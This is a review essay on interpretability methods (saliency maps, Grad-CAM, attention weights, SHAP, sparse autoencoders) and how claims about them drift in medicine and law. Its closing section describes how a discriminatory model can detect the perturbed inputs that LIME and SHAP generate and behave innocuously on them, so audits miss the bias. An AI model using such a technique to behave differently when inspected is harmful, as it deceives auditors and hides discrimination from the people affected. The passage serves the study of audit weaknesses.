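# How interpretability claims change as they travel from machine-learning labs into medicine, biology and law

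## What the three methods compute and how a claim about them can change

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. An automatic procedure chooses the millions or billions of numbers that make up a neural network, and looking at them one by one reveals very little, so researchers have built tools that summarise what happens inside. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that affected the output. Attention weights are numbers that certain models already compute as they run, and that people display as an explanation. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal state into a long list of candidate concepts. SHAP, a close relative of the saliency map, divides a prediction among its input variables.

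Machine-learning researchers devised these methods, and people in medicine, biology and law later adopted them. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, gathered about 5,200 papers on explaining AI systems, dating up to the end of 2022. The number of medical papers grew exponentially, with jumps in 2016, 2018 and 2021, and they cited the computer-science papers far more often than computer scientists cited them. The papers that introduced SHAP, the plain gradient map and Grad-CAM were among the five computer-science papers that computer scientists in the field cited most. Jacovi warns that the collection leans towards computer science, but it shows clearly enough that ideas moved mainly from computer science to medicine. A method that ranks pixels by their influence on a score can be described in a hospital as showing why the computer diagnosed pneumonia. Understanding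 what changed between those two descriptions requires knowing what the methods calculate.

### Models, activations and gradients

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the right answers, after which the weights stay fixed. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input.

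A gradient is a list of the rates at which the output would change if each input, or each activation, changed slightly while the rest stayed fixed. For an output $y = 3a - 2b$, the gradient is $(3, -2)$. In a deep network, these rates depend on the input, so a gradient holds only near the input used to calculate it. Back-propagation, a standard algorithm, computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network, so gradient methods need very little computation.

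### Heatmaps from gradients

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for one class, such as "dog". They started from an easy case. If the score is linear, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, then the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. The score of a deep network is nothing like linear, so they replaced it, in the neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$, with its best straight-line approximation. The weights of that approximation are the gradient:

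$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A colour image has three values per pixel, and the map keeps the largest of the three in absolute size, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$.

Simonyan and his co-authors interpreted bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected them to lie on the object. They tested how well the maps located objects by using them to draw boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels. They did not present the map as the reason for a decision, and the formula gives some grounds for caution about reading it that way. It takes absolute values, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a score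 rises as a patch darkens, then levels off. If the patch is already well past that point, the gradient there is zero, even though blanking out the patch would wipe out the score.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), takes the gradient deeper inside the network. The image classifiers of that period slide many small filters across the picture, and each filter yields a feature map, a coarse grid of activations recording where in the picture the filter responded. Grad-CAM works on the last such layer, where the grids in the networks they used measured 14 by 14. For a class $c$ with score $y^c$, each feature map $A^k$ gets a single weight, the average of the score's gradient over all $Z$ cells of the map:

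$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps with the negative cells set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Two feature maps of four cells each are enough to see it work. Let

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the gradient of the "cat" score averages 0.5 over the cells of $A^1$ and $-1$ over the cells of $A^2$. Then

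$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.5\,A^1-A^2\right)=\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix}2&-3\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the top-left quarter of the picture lights up. Software then stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph and lays it on top, so Grad-CAM pictures look like blurry patches of colour.

Different gradients can produce the same heatmap because the method averages them. An average of 0.5 over $A^1$ could come from a gradient of 0.5 in every cell, or from a gradient of 2 in the bottom-right cell and zero in the other three. In the second case, a small change to the top-left activation of $A^1$ would not change the score, but the heatmap would still have its one bright patch at the top left.

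Selvaraju and colleagues claimed much more for their heatmap, Grad-CAM, than Simonyan's group had for theirs. They wrote that they make existing deep models "interpretable without altering their architecture". They also ran tests, which was unusual at the time. In one, they showed 43 online workers visualisations of pictures containing two objects and asked which object each visualisation depicted. The workers chose correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharpened version, and 44% of the time with the older technique it builds on. To test how well the heatmap matched the model, they covered patches of each image in turn, recorded how much the model's score changed, and compared the resulting map with the heatmap. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, averaged 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for the three older methods.

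Grad-CAM did better than competing methods on this test, but the match was still weak. The abstract describes its visualisations as "more faithful to the underlying model". The conclusion repeats this comparison, but two sentences later it describes Grad-CAM as "providing faithful visual explanations", without the comparison.

### Attention weights

Attention began as a fix for a fault in machine translation. Earlier neural systems squeezed a whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and long sentences suffered. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector $h_j$ for each source word instead. For each word $i$ of the translation, their model combines these vectors in a weighted average, and recalculates the weights every time:

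$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

A small network inside the model computes the score $e_{ij}$, which measures how well source position $j$ matches the next output word. The second formula, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

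A grid of these weights, with source words along one side and translated words along the other, is easy to read as a record of which words mattered. Bahdanau and colleagues read it this way, writing that the weight "reflects the importance" of its vector in producing the next word. Their evidence was four sentences. In one, the model translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the word order, and the large weights correctly followed the reversal. They called the alignments "linguistically plausible" and said they agreed well with intuition. Their main claim was about translation quality, which they measured properly on 3,003 test sentences.

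Each $h_j$ contains information about the whole source sentence, with a strong focus on the words near position $j$, so a large weight on the seventh vector in the grid is not quite a large weight on the seventh word.

With the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, attention became the main working part of the network. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the calculation for a whole sentence at once:

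$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$ (queries) and $K$ (keys) are vectors of length $d_k$. Multiplying them gives the match scores, the softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights are used to average the rows of $V$ (values). This is the same weighted average as before, but the standard model runs eight of these calculations, or heads, side by side in every attention layer, for a total of 144 heads over the encoder and decoder. Anyone who shows "the attention" of such a model has picked one head or averaged over several, and most heads average vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

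Vaswani and colleagues wrote that, as a "side benefit, self-attention could yield more interpretable models", and that many heads "appear to exhibit" behaviour related to grammar and meaning. They included some example pictures but did not test either claim.

### SHAP

Much medical and legal data comes as a table, with one row per patient or defendant, and there the usual tool is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. The players here are the $M$ input variables, and the winnings are the model's output for one case. Write $v(S)$ for the output one would expect knowing only the variables in the set $S$. The share of variable $i$ is then

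$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all the variables. The bracket is the change that $i$ makes when it joins the variables in $S$. The fraction in front averages that change over every order in which the variables could arrive.

Lundberg and Lee used a small example in a study with people. A sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if neither. For a patient with both, if fever is counted first, it adds 5 and cough then subtracts 3. If cough is counted first, the roles swap. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom's share is $(5-3)/2 = 1$, and the shares add up to the score of 2, as they should. But the shares do not predict what would happen if one symptom went away. Fever's share is plus one, yet losing the fever would raise this patient's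 score by 3, from 2 to 5.

Their central result is a proof that only one additive division of a prediction among variables satisfies three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's share does not fall if the model changes so that the variable contributes more. They also found that people who read how a score worked and then divided the credit by hand agreed with SHAP much more than with two rival methods.

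They say the uniqueness holds for a given way of treating absent variables. The definition uses the model's average output given the known variables. Their practical estimates usually assume that the variables are independent, which in effect fills the gaps with values from other people's records. If the variables include age and body weight, this can produce records of four-year-olds weighing ninety kilograms, a kind of record the model was never trained on. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare the two treatments and note that they coincide only when the variables are independent. Otherwise, each treatment gives its own set of Shapley values, and the theorem does not establish which set to use.

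### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far attach numbers to the input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are instead used to work out what the activations in the middle of a network represent. Looking at one neuron at a time mostly fails because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

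The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts occur in any one piece of text, a network can store far more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, with a little interference between them. If this hypothesis is right, the right units of analysis are directions, which researchers have to find.

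An SAE looks for them by training a second, much simpler network on the activations of the first. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a usually longer list of non-negative numbers $\mathbf{c}$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from that list:

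$$\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=M^\top\mathbf{c}=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Each row $\mathbf{f}_i$ of the matrix $M$ is an SAE feature, a direction in the space of activations, and $c_i$ measures how strongly it is present. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x})=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the numbers in $\mathbf{c}$, which pushes most of them to zero, so that a handful of features has to account for each activation. The setting $\alpha$ determines the relative weight of the two terms. The formula has no term for what a feature means, so a person or another language model labels the feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active and proposing a description.

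Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions. A second model then used each description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity became the feature's interpretability score. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. Even the feature with the negative score had a plausible label, "actions performed by a subject or object". On average, the features scored well above single neurons and several older decompositions in the early layers, but had little advantage in the last. The paper therefore supports a comparison, by an automated measure, in two small models. Cunningham and colleagues also reported that replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. They found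 a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no natural stopping point, and took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied a Transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 features. They took an "agnostic position" on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of such features or the features are a convenient description after the fact. They leaned towards the first view because similar features appeared in a second model trained from a different random start. They also noted that an SAE could in theory pick up patterns in the training text that the network itself doesn't use, so they switched features off and watched the output. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their text but 81% of the places where one feature was active, and removing that feature made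 the model worse at predicting Arabic. They said they had picked this and the other detailed examples for being easy to analyse. Anthropic's own summary, *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), kept the most important qualifier, "small transformer models".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of the methods above later ran into negative results, and most of the trouble comes from the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a clear case of plausibility without faithfulness. Researchers trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits with the labels shuffled at random, so that it could do no better than guess on new pictures. They then used several saliency methods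 to explain its output for a picture of a zero. Many of the maps traced the ring of the zero neatly, much as they did for a properly trained network. A reader would have found them convincing, even though the network had not learned to recognize zeros.

A heatmap can also describe a model accurately when the reason it shows for a prediction is absurd. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures in each class the same, and retrained the model, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The retraining makes the case persuasive because it tested their reading of the heatmaps by other means.

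The early evidence for these methods was often that their explanations seemed plausible. Bahdanau's group appealed to linguistic intuition. Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should agree with the one a person would give, though they chose people who knew how the model worked. Both tests are reasonable, but an explanation can pass either one and still be wrong about the model.

### Four ways a claim can change

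Sociologists of science were studying how claims gain and lose qualifications long before saliency maps existed. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar reported on two years of observation at the Salk Institute in California, a biology laboratory where much of the daily work went into wording statements. They sorted statements by their qualifiers, from open speculation, through "so-and-so reported that A affects B" and then the bare "A affects B", to facts so settled that nobody bothers to state them. They argued that a statement becomes a fact as other writers repeat it with fewer qualifiers. Knowledge often accumulates this way, but dropping a qualifier is a problem when no new evidence supports doing so.

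With interpretability methods, four changes are worth telling apart.

1. *A qualifier is dropped.* "Self-attention could yield more interpretable models" becomes "self-attention makes models interpretable".
2. *A necessary condition becomes a sufficient one.* "An SAE that has found the model's concepts will rebuild its activations well" becomes "this SAE rebuilds the activations well, so it has found the model's concepts".
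3. *A statement about the model becomes one about the world.* "A high creatinine value raised the predicted risk" becomes "high creatinine raises the risk".
4. *Use of a method becomes a property of the system.* "We ran Grad-CAM on our classifier" becomes "our explainable classifier".

The second is the logical error of treating a necessary condition as sufficient. It is easy to make because the tests available for a method usually check necessary conditions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) say that passing SAE benchmarks may be necessary, but is not sufficient evidence of a meaningful decomposition.

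The third change has roots in the founding papers. Lundberg and Lee open by saying that correctly interpreting a model "supports understanding of the process being modeled". That may be true of a very good model, but their theorem concerns only the model. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods measure association relative to some chosen reference data, and that a causal reading needs further assumptions, which authors rarely state. They also distinguish interpretability from attribution, which is the distinction behind the fourth change. They define interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure. Attribution is an operation on a single prediction, and it leaves the model as opaque as it was.

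Several of the changes can happen in one sentence. In *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, an undated post on the blog of the software company Galileo, Bronsdon writes that sparse autoencoders "make AI 70% interpretable". The 70% comes from human raters and, by the post's own account, is the share of features that mapped cleanly onto single concepts, but the quoted phrase presents it as a share of AI. The post also names the model as GPT-2 Small, which has twelve layers, but Bricken's group studied a one-layer model.

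A 2009 study in the *BMJ* by Steven Greenberg, a neurologist, shows how far such drift can go in ordinary science. Greenberg took a single claim, that the protein β-amyloid is produced in, and damages, the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis. He then mapped every citation about it among the English-language papers in PubMed, the main medical index. The network contained 242 papers, 675 citations and 220,553 chains of citation supporting the claim. Papers with experimental data in its favour received 94% of the citations to the early data, and six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it shared the remaining 6%. Reviews and other papers with no data of their own multiplied the apparent support. In some chains, a later author cited a hypothesis as fact, with no experiment in between. Greenberg found the same distortions in successful grant applications. He studied one claim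 in one small field, and chose it because he already doubted it, so his numbers don't measure how common the problem is, but they do show that it can happen without fraud or any single careless author.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that the people most certain about a technology are those who are committed to it and use its results without producing them. The engineers who built the guidance systems knew their weak points and had doubts, and outsiders opposed to the programme had more. A hospital that buys an image classifier with heatmaps, or a biologist who downloads a trained SAE, is in roughly the same position as MacKenzie's committed users. If MacKenzie's pattern carries over, the boldest wording should come from adopters. The Grad-CAM paper is a reason not to rely too heavily on this pattern, because the method's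 own developers wrote an unqualified "faithful" as well as the more careful "more faithful".

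## Laboratory tests of saliency maps and attention weights

Machine-learning researchers stated most of the important caveats about saliency maps and attention weights between 2016 and 2020. These dates matter because adopters of a method can repeat only the caveats that somebody has already stated. The best-known test is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which begins by comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter involves no trained model, yet its output looks strikingly like some saliency maps. Anyone who judges heatmaps by eye could therefore mistake the edges in a photograph for an explanation of the model.

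### Destroying what the network has learned

Their remedy was to remove what a network had learned and see whether its heatmaps changed. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned was left. For Inception v3, a large image classifier, this took 17 steps. At each step they redrew the heatmap for the same picture and compared it with the one from the trained network. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest alone, to see which layers a method depended on.

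The label test is the shuffled-label experiment described earlier, which produced neat heatmaps of a handwritten zero. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network that memorised the shuffled labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. They gave a medical reason for the test. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been about the link between a scan and its diagnosis.

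The researchers compared heatmaps using rank correlation, structural similarity (SSIM), and a measure of whether edges run in the same directions. They calculated rank correlation with and without the signs of the pixel scores, and this made a large difference. For example, maps with scores (0.9, −0.5, 0.1) and (−0.9, 0.5, −0.1) are identical if the signs are ignored but rank the pixels in opposite orders if they are kept.

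The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient map that sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which makes the picture much cleaner. In the weight test, its maps barely changed however many layers were random, so they depended very little on what the network had learned. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, even though it had worked best for the online workers in the experiment by Selvaraju's group.

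In a medical example in the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. Its Guided Backprop map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

Integrated Gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. It compares the image $x$ with a reference image $x'$, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

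$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a black reference, the factor in front of the integral is the image itself, so its outline tends to appear in the map whatever the gradients are. The shape of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. But randomization scrambled the signs of the map's values almost at once, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero.

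Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show why edges appear in heatmaps. The network slides one random 3-by-3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it give a positive output. Across a patch of even colour that pattern is the same everywhere, so the heatmap is flat. At an edge the pattern changes and the heatmap shows a line, even though the network has learned nothing.

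### What a failure and a pass establish

The tests replace a network's learned weights with random ones. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, this should change the heatmap. If the heatmap stays the same, the method that produced it is unfit for any task that needs a faithful explanation of the model, such as debugging it or finding out why it made a prediction.

Passing these tests does not show that a method is faithful to the model. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random-number generator and then coloured the pixels at random would pass but explain nothing. A less artificial example is Grad-CAM, which passed both tests but, in its developers' own experiment, only weakly matched the effect of covering up parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues offered the tests as checks to run before using a method, and did not claim that passing showed faithfulness.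 They hoped that the paper would be a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Criticism of the test

Objections began before the full paper appeared. A workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in *A Note about*, defending Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent. They pointed out that nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical picture of a handwritten digit are black. With a black reference image, those pixels score exactly zero for any network, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the images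 by random numbers gave a similar correlation, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy. They blamed the similar-looking pictures on the same loss of signs. When they drew positive and negative scores separately, parts of a digit changed sign as they randomised the network. They conceded that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, so heatmaps need to be drawn more carefully. The full paper reported results with and without signs.

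*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) challenged the unstated assumption that the correct heatmaps for a trained network and a random one differ. Unless they do, a failure doesn't count against the method. In a picture of a single digit on black, both networks can respond only to the digit, so two similar heatmaps may both be correct. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks where the correct heatmaps had to differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group of classes. Guided Backprop, which had failed on ordinary pictures, passed this test. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

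Their evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to refute the general claim that Guided Backprop ignores a network's weights. They accepted that nobody should debug a model with a method that ignores the model. They worried, however, that the test, when run properly, may be so easy to pass that it doesn't separate good methods from bad.

The similarity scores have a separate problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, set out. For two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two fractions for each small patch. The first compares the average scores of the two maps. The second compares their patterns:

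$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two maps within the patch, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. If the heatmaps are pure noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is this fraction when $c$ is small. Low similarity is the desired outcome of the test, so noise gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, which helps explain why the plain gradient did so well.

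Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the upper layers changes the network less than one might think. Many modern networks have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unaltered. When the researchers randomised a layer in one such network, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so a faithful heatmap ought to stay partly the same. They also covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred patches and measured the drop in the prediction. Guided Backprop did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of the order in the randomisation test.

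Covering up parts of an image is also flawed, because it produces pictures unlike any in the training set, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged. They recommended keeping the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check but no longer using its scores to rank methods. That seems right. A failure is strong evidence against using a method on that kind of network and picture, but weaker evidence about the method elsewhere. Passing the test shows even less than it first seemed to, because noise also passes.

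Researchers still run the weight test routinely, and some still read too much into it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between a new classifier's heatmaps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Passing the test is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient. The MICCAI Educational Challenge's *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial for medical-imaging students with code run in 2026, makes a milder version of the same mistake. It includes randomisation tests on chest X-rays and warns repeatedly that plausible heatmaps can mislead, but it defines faithfulness as "whether the map changes when the learned model or target behavior changes", a definition that the random-colouring program also meets.

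Broader reviews from 2026 have moved away from looking for one good method. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind it, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which six methods often disagreed about the same prediction, with a median rank correlation below 0.5. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that experts verify a system's outputs instead of relying on explanations added afterwards, in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with more than forty authors. Part of their case is true by definition, because they define a post-hoc explanation of a black box as either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, so no experiment could support it. They do accept that post-hoc explanations can help developers find bugs.

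### Attention weights and the same prediction twice

Attention weights seem better candidates for an explanation than heatmaps, because the model uses them to compute its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined whether they explain the outputs of models that classify text, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. Two of their tasks used hospital discharge summaries, one to detect diabetes and one to tell chronic from acute anaemia. Most of the results concern recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages those vectors.

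They expected the weights in a faithful explanation to agree roughly with other measures of a word's importance, and they expected very different weights to lead to a different prediction.

They compared attention with two other measures, the gradient and the change in output after deleting a word. To measure how well two rankings of the words agreed, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. With no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs. Between attention and the gradient, τ averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 depending on the task and class, with 0.37 for film reviews and 0.38 for summaries classed as diabetic. When they replaced the recurrent part with a simple layer that handles each word by itself, the averages rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The likely cause of the lower agreement is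 therefore the mixing described earlier, since each word's vector in a recurrent network also carries information from the other words.

A toy case shows how different weights can give the same prediction. Suppose a review consists of the words "superb", "film" and "overlong", and their vectors contribute 3, 1 and −1 points towards a positive verdict. The model's score is the weighted average. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1,

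$$0.1\times 3 + 0.8\times 1 + 0.1\times(-1) = 1$$

and with weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45,

$$0.45\times 3 + 0.1\times 1 + 0.45\times(-1) = 1$$

One heatmap highlights "film" and the other gives it almost no weight, but the score is 1 in both cases. Any weights of the form $(t,\ 1-2t,\ t)$ give the same score. Longer texts allow more variation, because a text of $T$ words has $T$ weights, which only have to add up to one and produce the given score. That leaves $T-2$ of them free to vary, as long as every weight stays positive.

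Jain and Wallace found such alternatives in real models. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often hardly changed, even where one word had held a large share. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping a classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For one scathing film review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the alternative weights stressed "was", and the output was 0.01 with both. The summaries classed as diabetic were an exception. A few words in them probably indicate the diagnosis, and moving the weight off those words did change the prediction.

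"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges several limits. Gradients are not a ground truth for importance. Many irrelevant words may lower τ, the rank correlation, even if agreement on the top few words is strong. The model might never produce the alternative attention weights by itself. The experiments also focused on recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and a handful of attention designs. Warnings, like promises, can lose their qualifiers. The introduction limits the conclusion with "at least for RNN-based models", but the abstract states that standard attention modules "do not provide meaningful explanations", and the title has no qualifier.

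### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the substituted weights. In a working model, a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network has adapted to it. Jain and Wallace had overridden that component separately for every text, so they had not shown that any single model would produce their alternative weights. Such alternatives are unsurprising, because an average film review in the data has 179 words and the weights on those words have to reproduce only one number. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false, since attention might provide one of several explanations.

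They then proposed four tests and ran them on the classification tasks.

1. Fix all the attention weights at the same value and retrain. If accuracy holds up, the model never needed attention, and its weights can't tell anyone much. On two news tasks the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those tasks. On diabetes it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
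2. Train the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For short film-review sentences they were stable. For summaries without diabetes they already varied a good deal, which makes the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less impressive there.
3. Give the weights to a much simpler model that sees each word in isolation, and check whether they help it.
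4. Train a complete rival model to make the same predictions with different attention weights across a whole dataset.

The rival models succeeded. On film reviews the rival scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with clearly different weights, though the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. But when the simpler model received the rivals' weights, it usually did badly:

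| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This is the best evidence in attention's favour. Ordinary training leads the weights to pick out words that are useful enough for the task to help a different model, and rival weights usually can't match that. But the table measures only whether the words are informative. It does not establish that the original network relied on them in the way its weights suggest, as it must have if the weights are a faithful explanation.

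Wiegreffe and Pinter recognised this gap. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible account or a faithful one. A plausible account can be tested by asking people, and the existence of alternatives is no objection to it. But if someone wants the one true link between input and output, they wrote, the success of their own rival models should be a reason for caution. Despite their titles, the two papers agree that attention weights alone do not establish why the model reached its prediction in these networks, which is the point that matters most to a doctor or a judge.

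Later work has produced mixed evidence and has not settled the dispute. According to Chaszczewicz's 2023 overview, Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing words with large gradients flipped a model's decision more easily than removing words with large attention weights. Vashishth and colleagues (2019) argued that attention explains more in other kinds of language task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports a failed attempt to train rival models with different attention weights for question answering and sentence inference. Neely and colleagues (2021) cast doubt on the correlation results, which both sides had accepted. They found little agreement among attribution methods generally, so a mismatch with any one of them proves little about attention.

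Chaszczewicz judged the debate still open. The original experiments used recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so their numbers can't be assumed to apply to a Transformer with a hundred or more heads. By 2026 some of the interest had shifted to what individual heads do. Afroogh and colleagues list attention heads among the components that mechanistic interpretability researchers study to work out a model's internal algorithm. That aim is more technical than showing a user which words mattered.

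### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

The tests so far assume an honest developer, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers one who wants a discriminatory model to pass an audit. LIME explains a prediction by altering the case slightly many times and fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs, and SHAP also feeds the model altered cases. Many of these cases look nothing like real people, such as the ninety-kilogram four-year-olds mentioned earlier. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell real records from altered ones. Their model used only race to decide on real records, but used an irrelevant variable on records the detector flagged as altered. They tried this on 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS data, which cover criminal history and predicted reoffending, and used similar set-ups for crime rates and credit. The explanations attributed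 the decisions to harmless variables instead of race or gender.

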